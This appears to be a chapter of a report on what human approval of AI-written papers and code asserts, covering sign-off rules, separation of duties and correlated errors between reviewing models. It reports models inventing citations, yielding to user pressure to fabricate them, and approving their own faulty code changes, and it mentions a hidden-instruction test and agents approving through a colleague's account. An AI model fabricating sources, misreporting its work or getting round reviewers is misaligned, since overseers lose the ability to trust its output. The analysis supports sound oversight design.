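The 70 runs came from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues ran the same ten topics under seven patterns of human input, from none to approval at each of the system's 23 stages. They report acceptance as a share of valid papers. The last column below converts this to a share of all ten topics, because a run that produces no valid paper is also a failure.

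| Human input | Stages with input | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Literature, experiment design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Early stages only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late stages only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six selected stages | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

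The best papers came from input at six selected stages: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, drafting and the final quality check. Early input made studies feasible, on one topic by cutting the plan from 240 experimental combinations to 60. Late input kept the paper's claims within what the measurements supported, but it couldn't supply evidence missing from the experiments. On the cross-validation topic, the guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, and the new run produced a usable comparison.

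Requiring approval at every stage produced worse results than input at six stages, even though it covered those six. Liu and colleagues explain that most of the extra actions were simple approvals, which added noise. It isn't obvious why approving a stage without changing it would make a paper worse, and with only one run per topic, the gap of two accepted papers may be partly luck. The paper also reports the number of interventions inconsistently, as 6 and 23 in its table but 19 and 29 in its text.

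More importantly, the "human" input came from a script of expert advice, prepared in advance and inserted at the chosen stages, not from a live researcher. The experiment measures how much good advice helps at each stage, but it can't show whether a busy person would notice the problem and give that advice. For approval gates, it suggests that a question about an experiment's design is more useful than another signature, and that the question has to come before the experiment runs. A gate at the end can stop a paper with an empty result, but only after the computing time has been used.

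### Refusal criteria in Paper Pilot

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system that uses a general-purpose language model to draft a paper one section at a time. A "manuscript owner", the person accountable for the paper, has to approve it at eight gates. Each gate has criteria, defined in advance, for when the owner should refuse approval and block progress.

| Gate | Grounds for refusal |
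|---|---|
| Scope | No defined journal, an unclear field or inconsistent naming |
| Literature | An unsupported source, missing bibliographic details or sources added without approval |
| Method | An unverified detail of the implementation or unclear human authority |
| Evidence | Missing data, an untraceable figure or an unsupported number |
| Claims | An invented result, an overclaim, an unsupported comparison or an unmarked inference |
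| AI reviewer's advice | Conflicting or unsupported recommendations, or signs that the reviewer's standards have drifted |
| Section | An unresolved placeholder, a citation gap or an unsupported method or result |
| Final release | Unapproved sections, incomplete references or a missing link to the code |

The criteria apply to individual claims. A language model extracts each claim from the draft and labels it as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. It then links the claim to its evidence, such as a citation, a data file or the log of a particular run. The owner confirms or corrects the labels. Assumptions and placeholders can't enter the final version unless the owner accepts them as stated limitations. AI reviewers may comment, but only the owner can decide whether the science is valid, the method is adequate, the evidence is sufficient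 and the paper should be released.

Approved text can still be edited, but if a revision adds a number, a comparison or a new interpretation, the changed text has to go through the evidence check and claim labelling again. This rule resembles the dismissal of stale approvals on a code platform.

Jha and colleagues tested some of the drafting rules on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Each model had to write a literature review on six subtopics with at least one citation for each, but the four papers it received covered only four of the subtopics. A program checked every citation against the preprint server's records. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 invented 34 of its 135 distinct citations (about 25%). Most of these combined a real identifier with the wrong author or year. GPT-4o-mini invented none, but it wrote confidently about every unsupported subtopic without citing anything.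 With the rules, the two models invented none of their 168 citations and marked 88 of 90 unsupported subtopics as gaps.

Jha and colleagues treat only this result as validated. Their other tests use made-up data or short tasks, but show where rules in a prompt fail. When the researchers asked for a more polished version of an approved paragraph, all 45 revisions made without the rules overstated the evidence in some way. With the rules, 28 of 45 still did, mainly by deleting words that expressed caution.

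In another test, the user insisted that the editor would not accept placeholders and demanded real citations. GPT-4o-mini complied on 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24. Neither model complied when the researchers hid a similar instruction in the source material. The pressure that worked came from the user, who was supposed to uphold the rule. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the writing model is weaker than AutoResearchClaw's registry, where a separate program can reject the draft even if the writing agent complies with such a demand.

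None of these tests involved an owner who approved or refused anything. The only demonstration of the eight gates is the Paper Pilot paper, which its authors wrote with the system. The refusal criteria are specific enough for another group to adopt, but nobody has shown that people apply them.

### Results that reached the public

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in around 500,000 lines of code. Lean had accepted the code, and other AI systems had done most of the checking that it matched the books.

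Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon objected. One examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were formalised, and couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Another reported that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. These remarks come from an online discussion about particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But they show that experts found serious mismatches that both Lean and the AI checkers had accepted, and found them only after the announcement.

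The same problem arises on a larger scale with OpenAI's release of 719 mathematics manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. Eigner and colleagues point out that human referees could not read all the manuscripts in any reasonable time. OpenAI's warning about the results without a Lean formalisation helps careful readers, but users still have to find the faulty results themselves.

A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true has less to read when the proof has been formalised. She can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the manuscript's theorem and rely on Lean to check the proof. This matters when proofs are very long. Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, while the theorem fits on one line. If she wants to rely on the written argument or one of its lemmas, she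 has to check that text separately, as the Navier–Stokes comparison shows. Roughly 58% of the main results have no formalisation, so a referee has to work through their proofs.

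## What a named person's approval asserts

A person who approves a pull request may mean that she read the whole change, checked what the tests and other reviewers found, accepts the remaining risk, or will answer for the outcome. A referee's recommendation to an editor is just as ambiguous, because it can be the same whether the referee worked through every step of a proof or only skimmed it.

| Claim | What she did about the evaluation script | What the claim leaves open |
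|---|---|---|
| I read every line | Went through the whole diff | Whether she understood it, and whether the program runs |
| I checked the findings of others | Opened the test results and the review agent's comments, and settled each one | Faults that no test or agent reported |
| I judge the risk acceptable | Weighed how much harm a wrong score could do and how fast the team could correct it | Whether the script is right |
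| I will answer for it | Agreed to explain and repair any error | Whether she looked at the script at all |

People sometimes make some of these claims without the others. Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, announced in July 2026 that he read none of the code his agents wrote and relied on many tests and quality measures instead. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the announcement and adds that Martin has since retreated from part of this practice. While he followed it, Martin could truthfully say that he had checked the findings and accepted the risk, but not that he had read the code. Anyone who assumed he had read it would not learn otherwise from a record containing only the word "approved".

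A gate should therefore specify what an approver claims by signing. Otherwise, two approvers can each sign believing that the other read the code. After a failure, the team also can't tell whether an approver missed the fault while reading the code or never agreed to read it.

The approver has a personal reason to want the meaning of her approval settled. Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the model wrote the bug. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release and is the only one the court can sentence. The developer may have meant only that the tests had passed. A written definition of approval wouldn't bind a court, but it would tell her what responsibility she was taking on before she signed.

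### Signatures that carry their meaning

Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997, covers electronic records that companies must keep under the agency's rules. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. This information must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record.

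Other provisions protect the link between the signature and the person. The company must tie each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record. Each signature belongs to one individual, and the company may not reassign it. Unless the signature uses biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. During one continuous session, the signer must give both for the first signature but only one for those that follow. The company also needs written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their signatures.

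GitHub's record of an approval already has most of what Part 11 requires, but it lacks the meaning of the approval, because "approved" could stand for any row of the table. A team could add the meaning with a short form that has options such as "I read the whole diff", "I read only the files that compute the score", and "I relied on the tests". The record is still valid if an approver claims a review they didn't do, and the scheme fails if an agent signs through the approver's account.

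### What the approver needs

An approval is worth something only if the approver could have found a fault and acted on it. She needs competence, time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse. The record of the approval doesn't show whether she had them.

A reviewer's competence depends on the change being reviewed. Someone who knows how language models format their answers may see at once that the corrected evaluation script shouldn't discard an answer that begins with a space, while a far more senior engineer who has never worked with such data may not.

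Anthropic merged roughly 30,000 changes a day on its busiest days in September 2026. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take 5,000 hours, a full day's work for 625 people. Some of that reading may not be needed, but nobody can claim to have done it if they didn't have the time.

Lorenzo Stoakes, an experienced reviewer who works on memory management in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), gave up most of his reviewing in the autumn of 2026, according to CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026), a Russian news report. He told colleagues that the volume of AI-made patches left him without time to review properly outside the areas he maintains. He divided the patches he used to receive among four other people. The kernel loses a skilled reviewer in those areas, but he will no longer be named as approving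 work he couldn't examine.

The approver needs access to more evidence than the diff. To judge the fix to the evaluation script, she needs some of the models' raw answers, the test log and the original request. If she has only the agent's summary, she can confirm that the summary is coherent and little else.

An approver may lack the power to refuse even when the "request changes" button works. Refusing delays a colleague, and she usually has to justify a refusal but not an approval. If her manager can overrule her or an administrator can merge the change anyway, the decision isn't hers, and she can't honestly claim to have accepted the risk.

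### The Qualified Person

European Union law provides most of these conditions for one named approver in medicine manufacturing, the Qualified Person, who must certify each batch of medicine before a company may release it for sale. Under Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the certificate means that the makers produced and checked the batch in line with the law, good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence that fixes its composition, production method and specifications.

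A Qualified Person must meet legal standards of competence. Directive 2001/83/EC normally requires a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years of practical experience with a licensed manufacturer, including the analysis and testing of medicines. Under Annex 16, she must also know in detail the steps she takes responsibility for and be able to show that she keeps up her training on the relevant products and processes.

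She doesn't run the laboratory tests herself. Annex 16 lets her delegate much of the checking and rely on the company's quality system, as long as she has continuing assurance that her reliance is justified. When she signs the certificate, she is therefore mostly making the second and fourth claims in the table, the second being that she checked the findings of others. When several sites make a product, a Qualified Person at one site can sign a confirmation for the steps done there and takes responsibility for them. The person who certifies the finished batch can rely on that confirmation, so the documents show who vouched for which part.

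Annex 16 also limits her discretion. When a machine has run outside its approved settings for an hour, for example, the annex allows her to certify the batch only if the product meets its registered specifications and the company has investigated the deviation and assessed its effect. She enters each certification in a register that inspectors can examine, and the company needs physical or electronic safeguards that keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock. A member state can suspend a Qualified Person once it opens proceedings against her for neglecting her duties.

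A software team could copy the defined claim, the register and the division of responsibility between signatures, but it would have more trouble copying the standard of comparison. Each batch repeats a process that regulators have already approved, and the Qualified Person checks it against a written authorisation, whereas a pull request is new every time and may come with only a two-line description. The list of frozen claims that Eigner and colleagues propose for research would give an approver something closer to a specification.

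### Authors who answer for the text

Publishers settled early on the fourth claim. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The people who submit a manuscript are responsible for everything in it, including AI-generated material. The committee's four conditions for authorship include final approval of the version to be published and agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

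In January 2023 arXiv announced a similar policy. Everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they were produced, including any false reference or plagiarised passage inserted by a language model. Authors must report significant use of such tools and may not list a tool as an author.

These rules prevent an author from blaming the model, but they don't require her to have read the paper carefully. The medical editors expect authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions, which lets a statistician sign a paper whose laboratory work she couldn't have checked. That confidence used to come from knowing the colleague who did the work. When an agent ran the experiments, there may be no such colleague on the author list. An author could sign ten machine-written manuscripts in an afternoon without reading any of them,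 and the rules would still hold her fully responsible for all ten.

### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The line doesn't assert that the code works. For AI-assisted patches, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI agent must never add the line.

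A companion document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, adds that contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. A maintainer who doubts this can ask for an explanation, demand extra testing or put the patch at the back of the queue. If the submitter can't defend the work, the maintainer may reject it without a detailed review, which saves time because the maintainer doesn't have to find a fault first.

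The project also separates some of the claims that GitHub combines. Its guide to submitting patches defines "Reviewed-by" as a statement that the person carried out a technical review, passed on any concerns, and considers the patch worthwhile and free of known problems that would count against including it. The statement explicitly does not guarantee that the patch will work. "Tested-by" records a successful test in some environment. A short patch to the AI policy, which Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated in July, has a sign-off from its author, Christian Brauner, three "Reviewed-by" lines from other developers, and a second sign-off from Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer who passed it on. Corbet had no technical objection, but he still hesitated to apply the patch because he doubted that setting such a policy was his role, and he asked for signs of a consensus.

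That patch concerned another label, "Assisted-by", which the kernel introduced in early 2026 to show that an AI tool had helped. The label originally named the model. Brauner's change replaced the name with "LLM", because he thought that model names advertised companies and gave reviewers little information. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the label from patches. Another developer suggested recording what the contributor had used the model for, such as design, code or tests.

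In October the Linux kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the AI-use label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), citing a count by the news site LWN, reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried it, about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. If he was even roughly right, reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule still sets expectations even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that the project should expect people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

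Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* noted in mid-October that the removal was still a proposed patch. The Linux kernel documentation now contains no request for the label. The project still asks contributors to describe their tools, prompts and testing in the text that accompanies a patch. Kubernetes, a large project for managing software on clusters of machines, has a similar policy. It requires disclosure but forbids contributors to credit an AI tool as a co-author or in an "assisted-by" line, according to a report quoted in a message on the kernel mailing list.

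The label described how a patch was made, while a sign-off records who is responsible for it, so the project could drop the label without weakening the sign-off. Submitters may still not understand their patches. Torvalds complained of a growing number of patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to direct the tools. But language models can also help people understand code. When Torvalds faced a reported bug in code too obscure for him to follow, he used them to make sense of it, and a test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013.

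The Linux kernel project has added machine review as well. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a review agent called Sashiko and a budget for running several models on each patch. If a maintainer relies on these machine-generated reports, his "Reviewed-by" moves from the first claim in the table towards the second. The current definition of the tag doesn't require him to disclose that reliance.

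### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site, one of which lasted nearly six hours. After the failures, it said, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described this as a new requirement on top of ordinary code review.

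Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also disputes the reported cause of the incidents, saying that only one involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. Amazon adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims. In the incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

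Press reports about Amazon's internal documents cast some doubt on this denial. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times's finding that an early version of the meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents over several months, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. She also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, which required engineers to get two reviews and document each change before deployment.

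It is unclear from these accounts whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Treadwell may have described a plan that Amazon then dropped or narrowed. The company could also have tightened review for certain systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, which would fit both the reported reset and the denial of a special rule for AI. The often-repeated statement that Amazon requires senior approval of AI-generated code is more definite than the evidence supports.

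Even in the Financial Times's version, the published wording doesn't make clear what the senior engineer's signature would assert. In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, the fault lay in advice taken from an old page. A senior engineer who agreed only to read the code might have found nothing wrong, while one who had to check the basis for the change could have asked where the advice came from, given enough time. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that measures computer use, in which time for focused work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. That before-and-after comparison covers many occupations, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's engineers, but any company that adds senior review has to find the time for it.

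Amazon did confirm one new human control after a separate incident at AWS, its cloud division. The safeguards it added include mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The reviewer decides whether someone may access the live system, which is a narrower question than whether a change is correct.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law specifies the conditions for oversight in more detail than what the overseer vouches for. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion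 without checking it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The act requires confirmation by two people in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd with a watch list. The user may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence and authority have each verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

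None of this applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

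Most of the work that passes through the gates described so far will stay outside Article 14 even then. The act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it doesn't cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An agent that fixes a laboratory's evaluation script therefore doesn't need an overseer under this law. Writing code isn't on the list of high-risk uses either, so a company that wants a person to approve its agents' changes has to make that rule itself.

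### Whether the name mainly absorbs blame

Critics of such arrangements doubt that the named person controls much. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. The operators still received much of the blame.

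An approver who has five minutes for a 900-line change is in a similar position. If the change fails, the record contains her name and the time of her approval, but not the name of the manager who decided how many changes she had to approve that day. Seemann compares this to Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's driving system in June 2026 on condition that the human driver pays attention and remains responsible.

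In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people work with such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. He would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. That justification would then go to public review.

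Defenders of named approval can reply that responsibility changes what people do when they also have the power to act on it. A Qualified Person who knows that an inspector may read the register has a reason to hold a doubtful batch, and the company can't lawfully sell the batch without her approval. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their accuracy. The medicine rules also divide responsibility between the signer and the company. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person is responsible for each batch's compliance, while the company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy.

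This reply works only where the organisation has supplied the means, and it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that the overseer can do the job. A degree, a register and a legal veto show that a Qualified Person can refuse a batch, but not how many bad batches she catches. Elish's objection suggests that a software team or research group could record, next to the approver's name, who set her workload, how many other changes she approved that day and whether anyone overruled her last refusal. An investigator could then see whether the fault lay with her review or with the conditions her manager set for it.

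## What a second person adds: separation of duties and the two-person rule

Many approval gates do not accept the approval of a change's own author, even if she rereads every line, goes through the test results, weighs the risk and agrees to answer for the outcome, as a good approver would. Accountants used the same rule against fraud long before there were computers. They required a second person to approve payments because an embezzler would approve her own.

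### Two keys

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. If different people keep the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

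A bank clerk who holds the second key to a safe-deposit box protects it by refusing to turn the key for a stranger, without looking inside. Similarly, a colleague who must approve a code change can refuse one that nobody asked for, even if she can't judge the code. Most teams also expect the approver to find mistakes, which is a separate benefit.

David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error in their records. In their example, a different employee handles each of four steps in a purchase: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment. An employee who could do all four could order goods from a company that doesn't exist and pay it.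 When the steps are divided, the records should match what happened unless the employees conspire.

Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that whoever creates or certifies a procedure may not run it on live data. In the running example, the person who wrote the evaluation script would not use it to produce the published score.

Each of the four employees also sees something different. The clerk at the loading bay knows whether a crate arrived, which nobody could learn by rereading the order. Two people who read the same diff don't have this advantage, and much of the disappointing evidence on double checks comes from cases where both people check the same thing.

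### Fixed roles and roles that change

Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Static separation gives each person a fixed role. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, a standard for state agencies, gives examples of work to divide among different people, such as development, testing and system administration. A permission list is enough to enforce static separation, because a developer never has the right to approve. Small teams struggle with it because they may not have anyone who can review code but never writes it.

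Under dynamic separation, anyone on the team may write a change or approve one, but nobody may do both for the same change. The system therefore has to record who did what in each transaction. Nash and Poland described a policy of this kind from commercial practice that the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

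GitHub's rule is dynamic, because the author of a pull request can't approve it but may approve a colleague's. However, the rule excludes only the person who opened the pull request. Suppose Ana opens a pull request, and Ben adds a commit to her branch and then approves the pull request. His approval counts, although nobody else has looked at his commit. A team can prevent this by requiring someone other than the last person who pushed code to approve the final revision.

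The two-person rule is stricter because two authorised people must agree before an action takes effect, as when the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. A team usually meets this rule without thinking about it when one person writes a change and a colleague approves it, but if an agent writes the change and one colleague approves it, only one person has agreed.

### What NIST and SLSA require

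*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for federal agencies and anyone else who wants to use it. It lists separation of duties and dual authorisation as separate controls. The separation-of-duties control requires an organisation to list the duties it wants to separate and set people's access to match. NIST adds that those who administer access should not also administer the audit records. An engineer who can switch off branch protection should therefore not control the log that records the change. NIST also warns that violations can span systems. For example, someone who cannot approve code on the code platform might still be able to use another system to deploy it without approval.

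Dual authorisation requires two authorised individuals to approve a chosen command before it runs. NIST presents it as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST also tells organisations to consider what happens when safety calls for an immediate response, since a second approver may be unavailable. A related control, which *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces, applies dual authorisation to system changes. It also requires both people to have the skill to tell whether the proposed change correctly implements what was approved, and holds them accountable for the change.

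These controls refer to individuals, and NIST's access rules treat a running program as acting on behalf of a user. On that reading, an engineer and her agents count as one individual, and so do two agents that she runs. According to NIST's list of changes, a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 did not change these controls.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that lets users of software judge how its producers made it. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for handling source code. Level 1 requires version control, level 2 a reliable history of who changed what, and level 3 technical enforcement of the organisation's own rules. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. In April, SLSA (2025) listed this level among the changes its contributors had made or proposed.

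A change satisfies level 4 if one trusted person uploads it and another reviews it, or if two trusted persons review it. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, no trusted person has uploaded it, so two must review it. If the agent opens it through an engineer's account, one colleague's review formally meets the requirement, even if the engineer never read the code.

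An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside packages, or a bot that copies code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if no one person can influence its identity or code alone. A coding agent fits this definition badly, because one person can write its instructions and it can be redirected by text in a file it reads.

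Approval under level 4 applies to the final revision and to one context, so a team that moves reviewed code to a different branch normally has to review it again. The team must also enforce its controls continuously. If it suspends review for an hour and merges something, it can claim the control only from a new starting revision.

### Two reviewers and the faults they both miss

Suppose two people review a change, and each misses 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. But some faults are hard for everyone to find, so the share that gets past both is usually higher.

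To measure how closely they are related, give each reviewer a 1 for every fault she misses and a 0 for every fault she catches. If each misses a share m, the variance of her scores is m(1 − m). The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of faults that both miss, minus m². The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so

share that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m).

With m = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, more than twice the 9% for independent reviewers.

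| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to add a second review. If r is 0.5, a reviewer who catches 70% of faults on her own catches only 35% of those her colleague missed.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark of known bugs gives an estimate of r for a person paired with an agent. The best agent missed a higher share of the bugs that people had missed than of those they had caught, which gives a correlation of about 0.17 once the formula allows for different miss rates. The researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so r could be different in a team's ordinary work.

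### When the second reviewer is a copy of the author

An agent that writes a change has already had the first chance to notice its faults. Suppose one copy of a model introduces a fault in 30% of the changes it writes, and a second copy misses 30% of faults when it reviews them. If the two copies' failures are unrelated, 9% of changes pass review with a fault. If their failures are perfectly correlated (r = 1), the review catches none of the faults and the figure stays at 30%.

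*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) reports a test close to this case. Models had to modernise old code without changing its behaviour, then judge whether their own versions behaved the same way. The behaviour changed in 262 cases, and the model that made the change approved it in 83 of them (31.7%). Models approved 36% of the changes in how the code handled numbers and 16% of those involving lazy evaluation, where a program delays a calculation until it needs the result.

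Five of the ten models approved almost none of their own faults, and the other five approved between 20% and 100%. One model changed the behaviour in 42% of its attempts and approved all of those faults, which is the r = 1 case of the formula. Another changed the behaviour most often, in 65% of its attempts, but caught all of its own faults.

The formula can't describe that second model with a single miss rate, because the model was much better at judging code than at writing it. A team therefore has to measure how many of the author model's faults the reviewer model approves, using the same models it works with. It also has to count the good changes that the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer could avoid approving any faults by rejecting everything.

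A second run of the same model can still add findings. Song found that pairs of reviews from the same model shared 52.2% of the findings that appeared in either review. This overlap doesn't show how many faults both runs miss.

A copy of the model that wrote the code may also write the tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites work in which test suites written by language models focused on the kinds of error such models make and neglected those that people make. The tests, code and review can then share the same misunderstanding.

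### How far different models err together

The obvious remedy is to use a model from another developer as the reviewer. Most of the evidence on this comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers can see which wrong answer each model picked.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

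This agreement rate differs from r because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas r depends on how often both get the same question wrong. The rate still matters to a gate because a reviewer who shares the author's mistaken belief will see the faulty code as correct, while one who is mistaken in a different way may still object. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models using their own answers as the key, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

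Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even across companies. A team that picks the two strongest models available, as most teams would, may therefore get less diversity than it expects, even if the models come from different companies.

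Later studies had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A gate that approves code by a majority vote of agents could likewise do worse than its best single agent. Investigating every objection, even from one agent, might work better, though many would be false alarms.

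*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions. On six questions, all four models answered wrongly, and most of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model were confident. Forty-six questions are too few for firm conclusions, and flaws in the questions may partly explain the shared errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that suits a gate better. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the cases where at least one of them is wrong. If two reviewers each miss 30%, both fail in 18% of the cases where at least one fails at r = 0, and in 48% at r = 0.5.

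None of these exam results gives a value of r for code review, where the reviewer examines a finished program and may be able to run it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) proposes the more useful test of whether the program is more correct after the review than before, with the reviewer's repairs and the faults it introduces counted separately. A team without such figures for its own pair of models has no good reason to multiply their miss rates as if the misses were independent.

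### Stolen accounts

Requiring a second person's approval means an attacker must control two accounts instead of one. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls a given account. If one account can both write and approve a change, the attacker succeeds with probability p. If the gate requires two specific accounts and break-ins are independent, the probability is p². At p = 1%, the risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

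The same formula applies to correlated break-ins, with p in place of m. If r is only 0.1, the attacker gets both accounts about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. One phishing message to the whole team could cause such a correlation. If a single laptop holds the credentials for both accounts, r is close to 1 and the risk is back near p. The same happens if an administrator can bypass the rule, or if an agent can both write a change and approve it through a colleague's account. Manji raises the possibility of such an agent from experience at Bashi AI.

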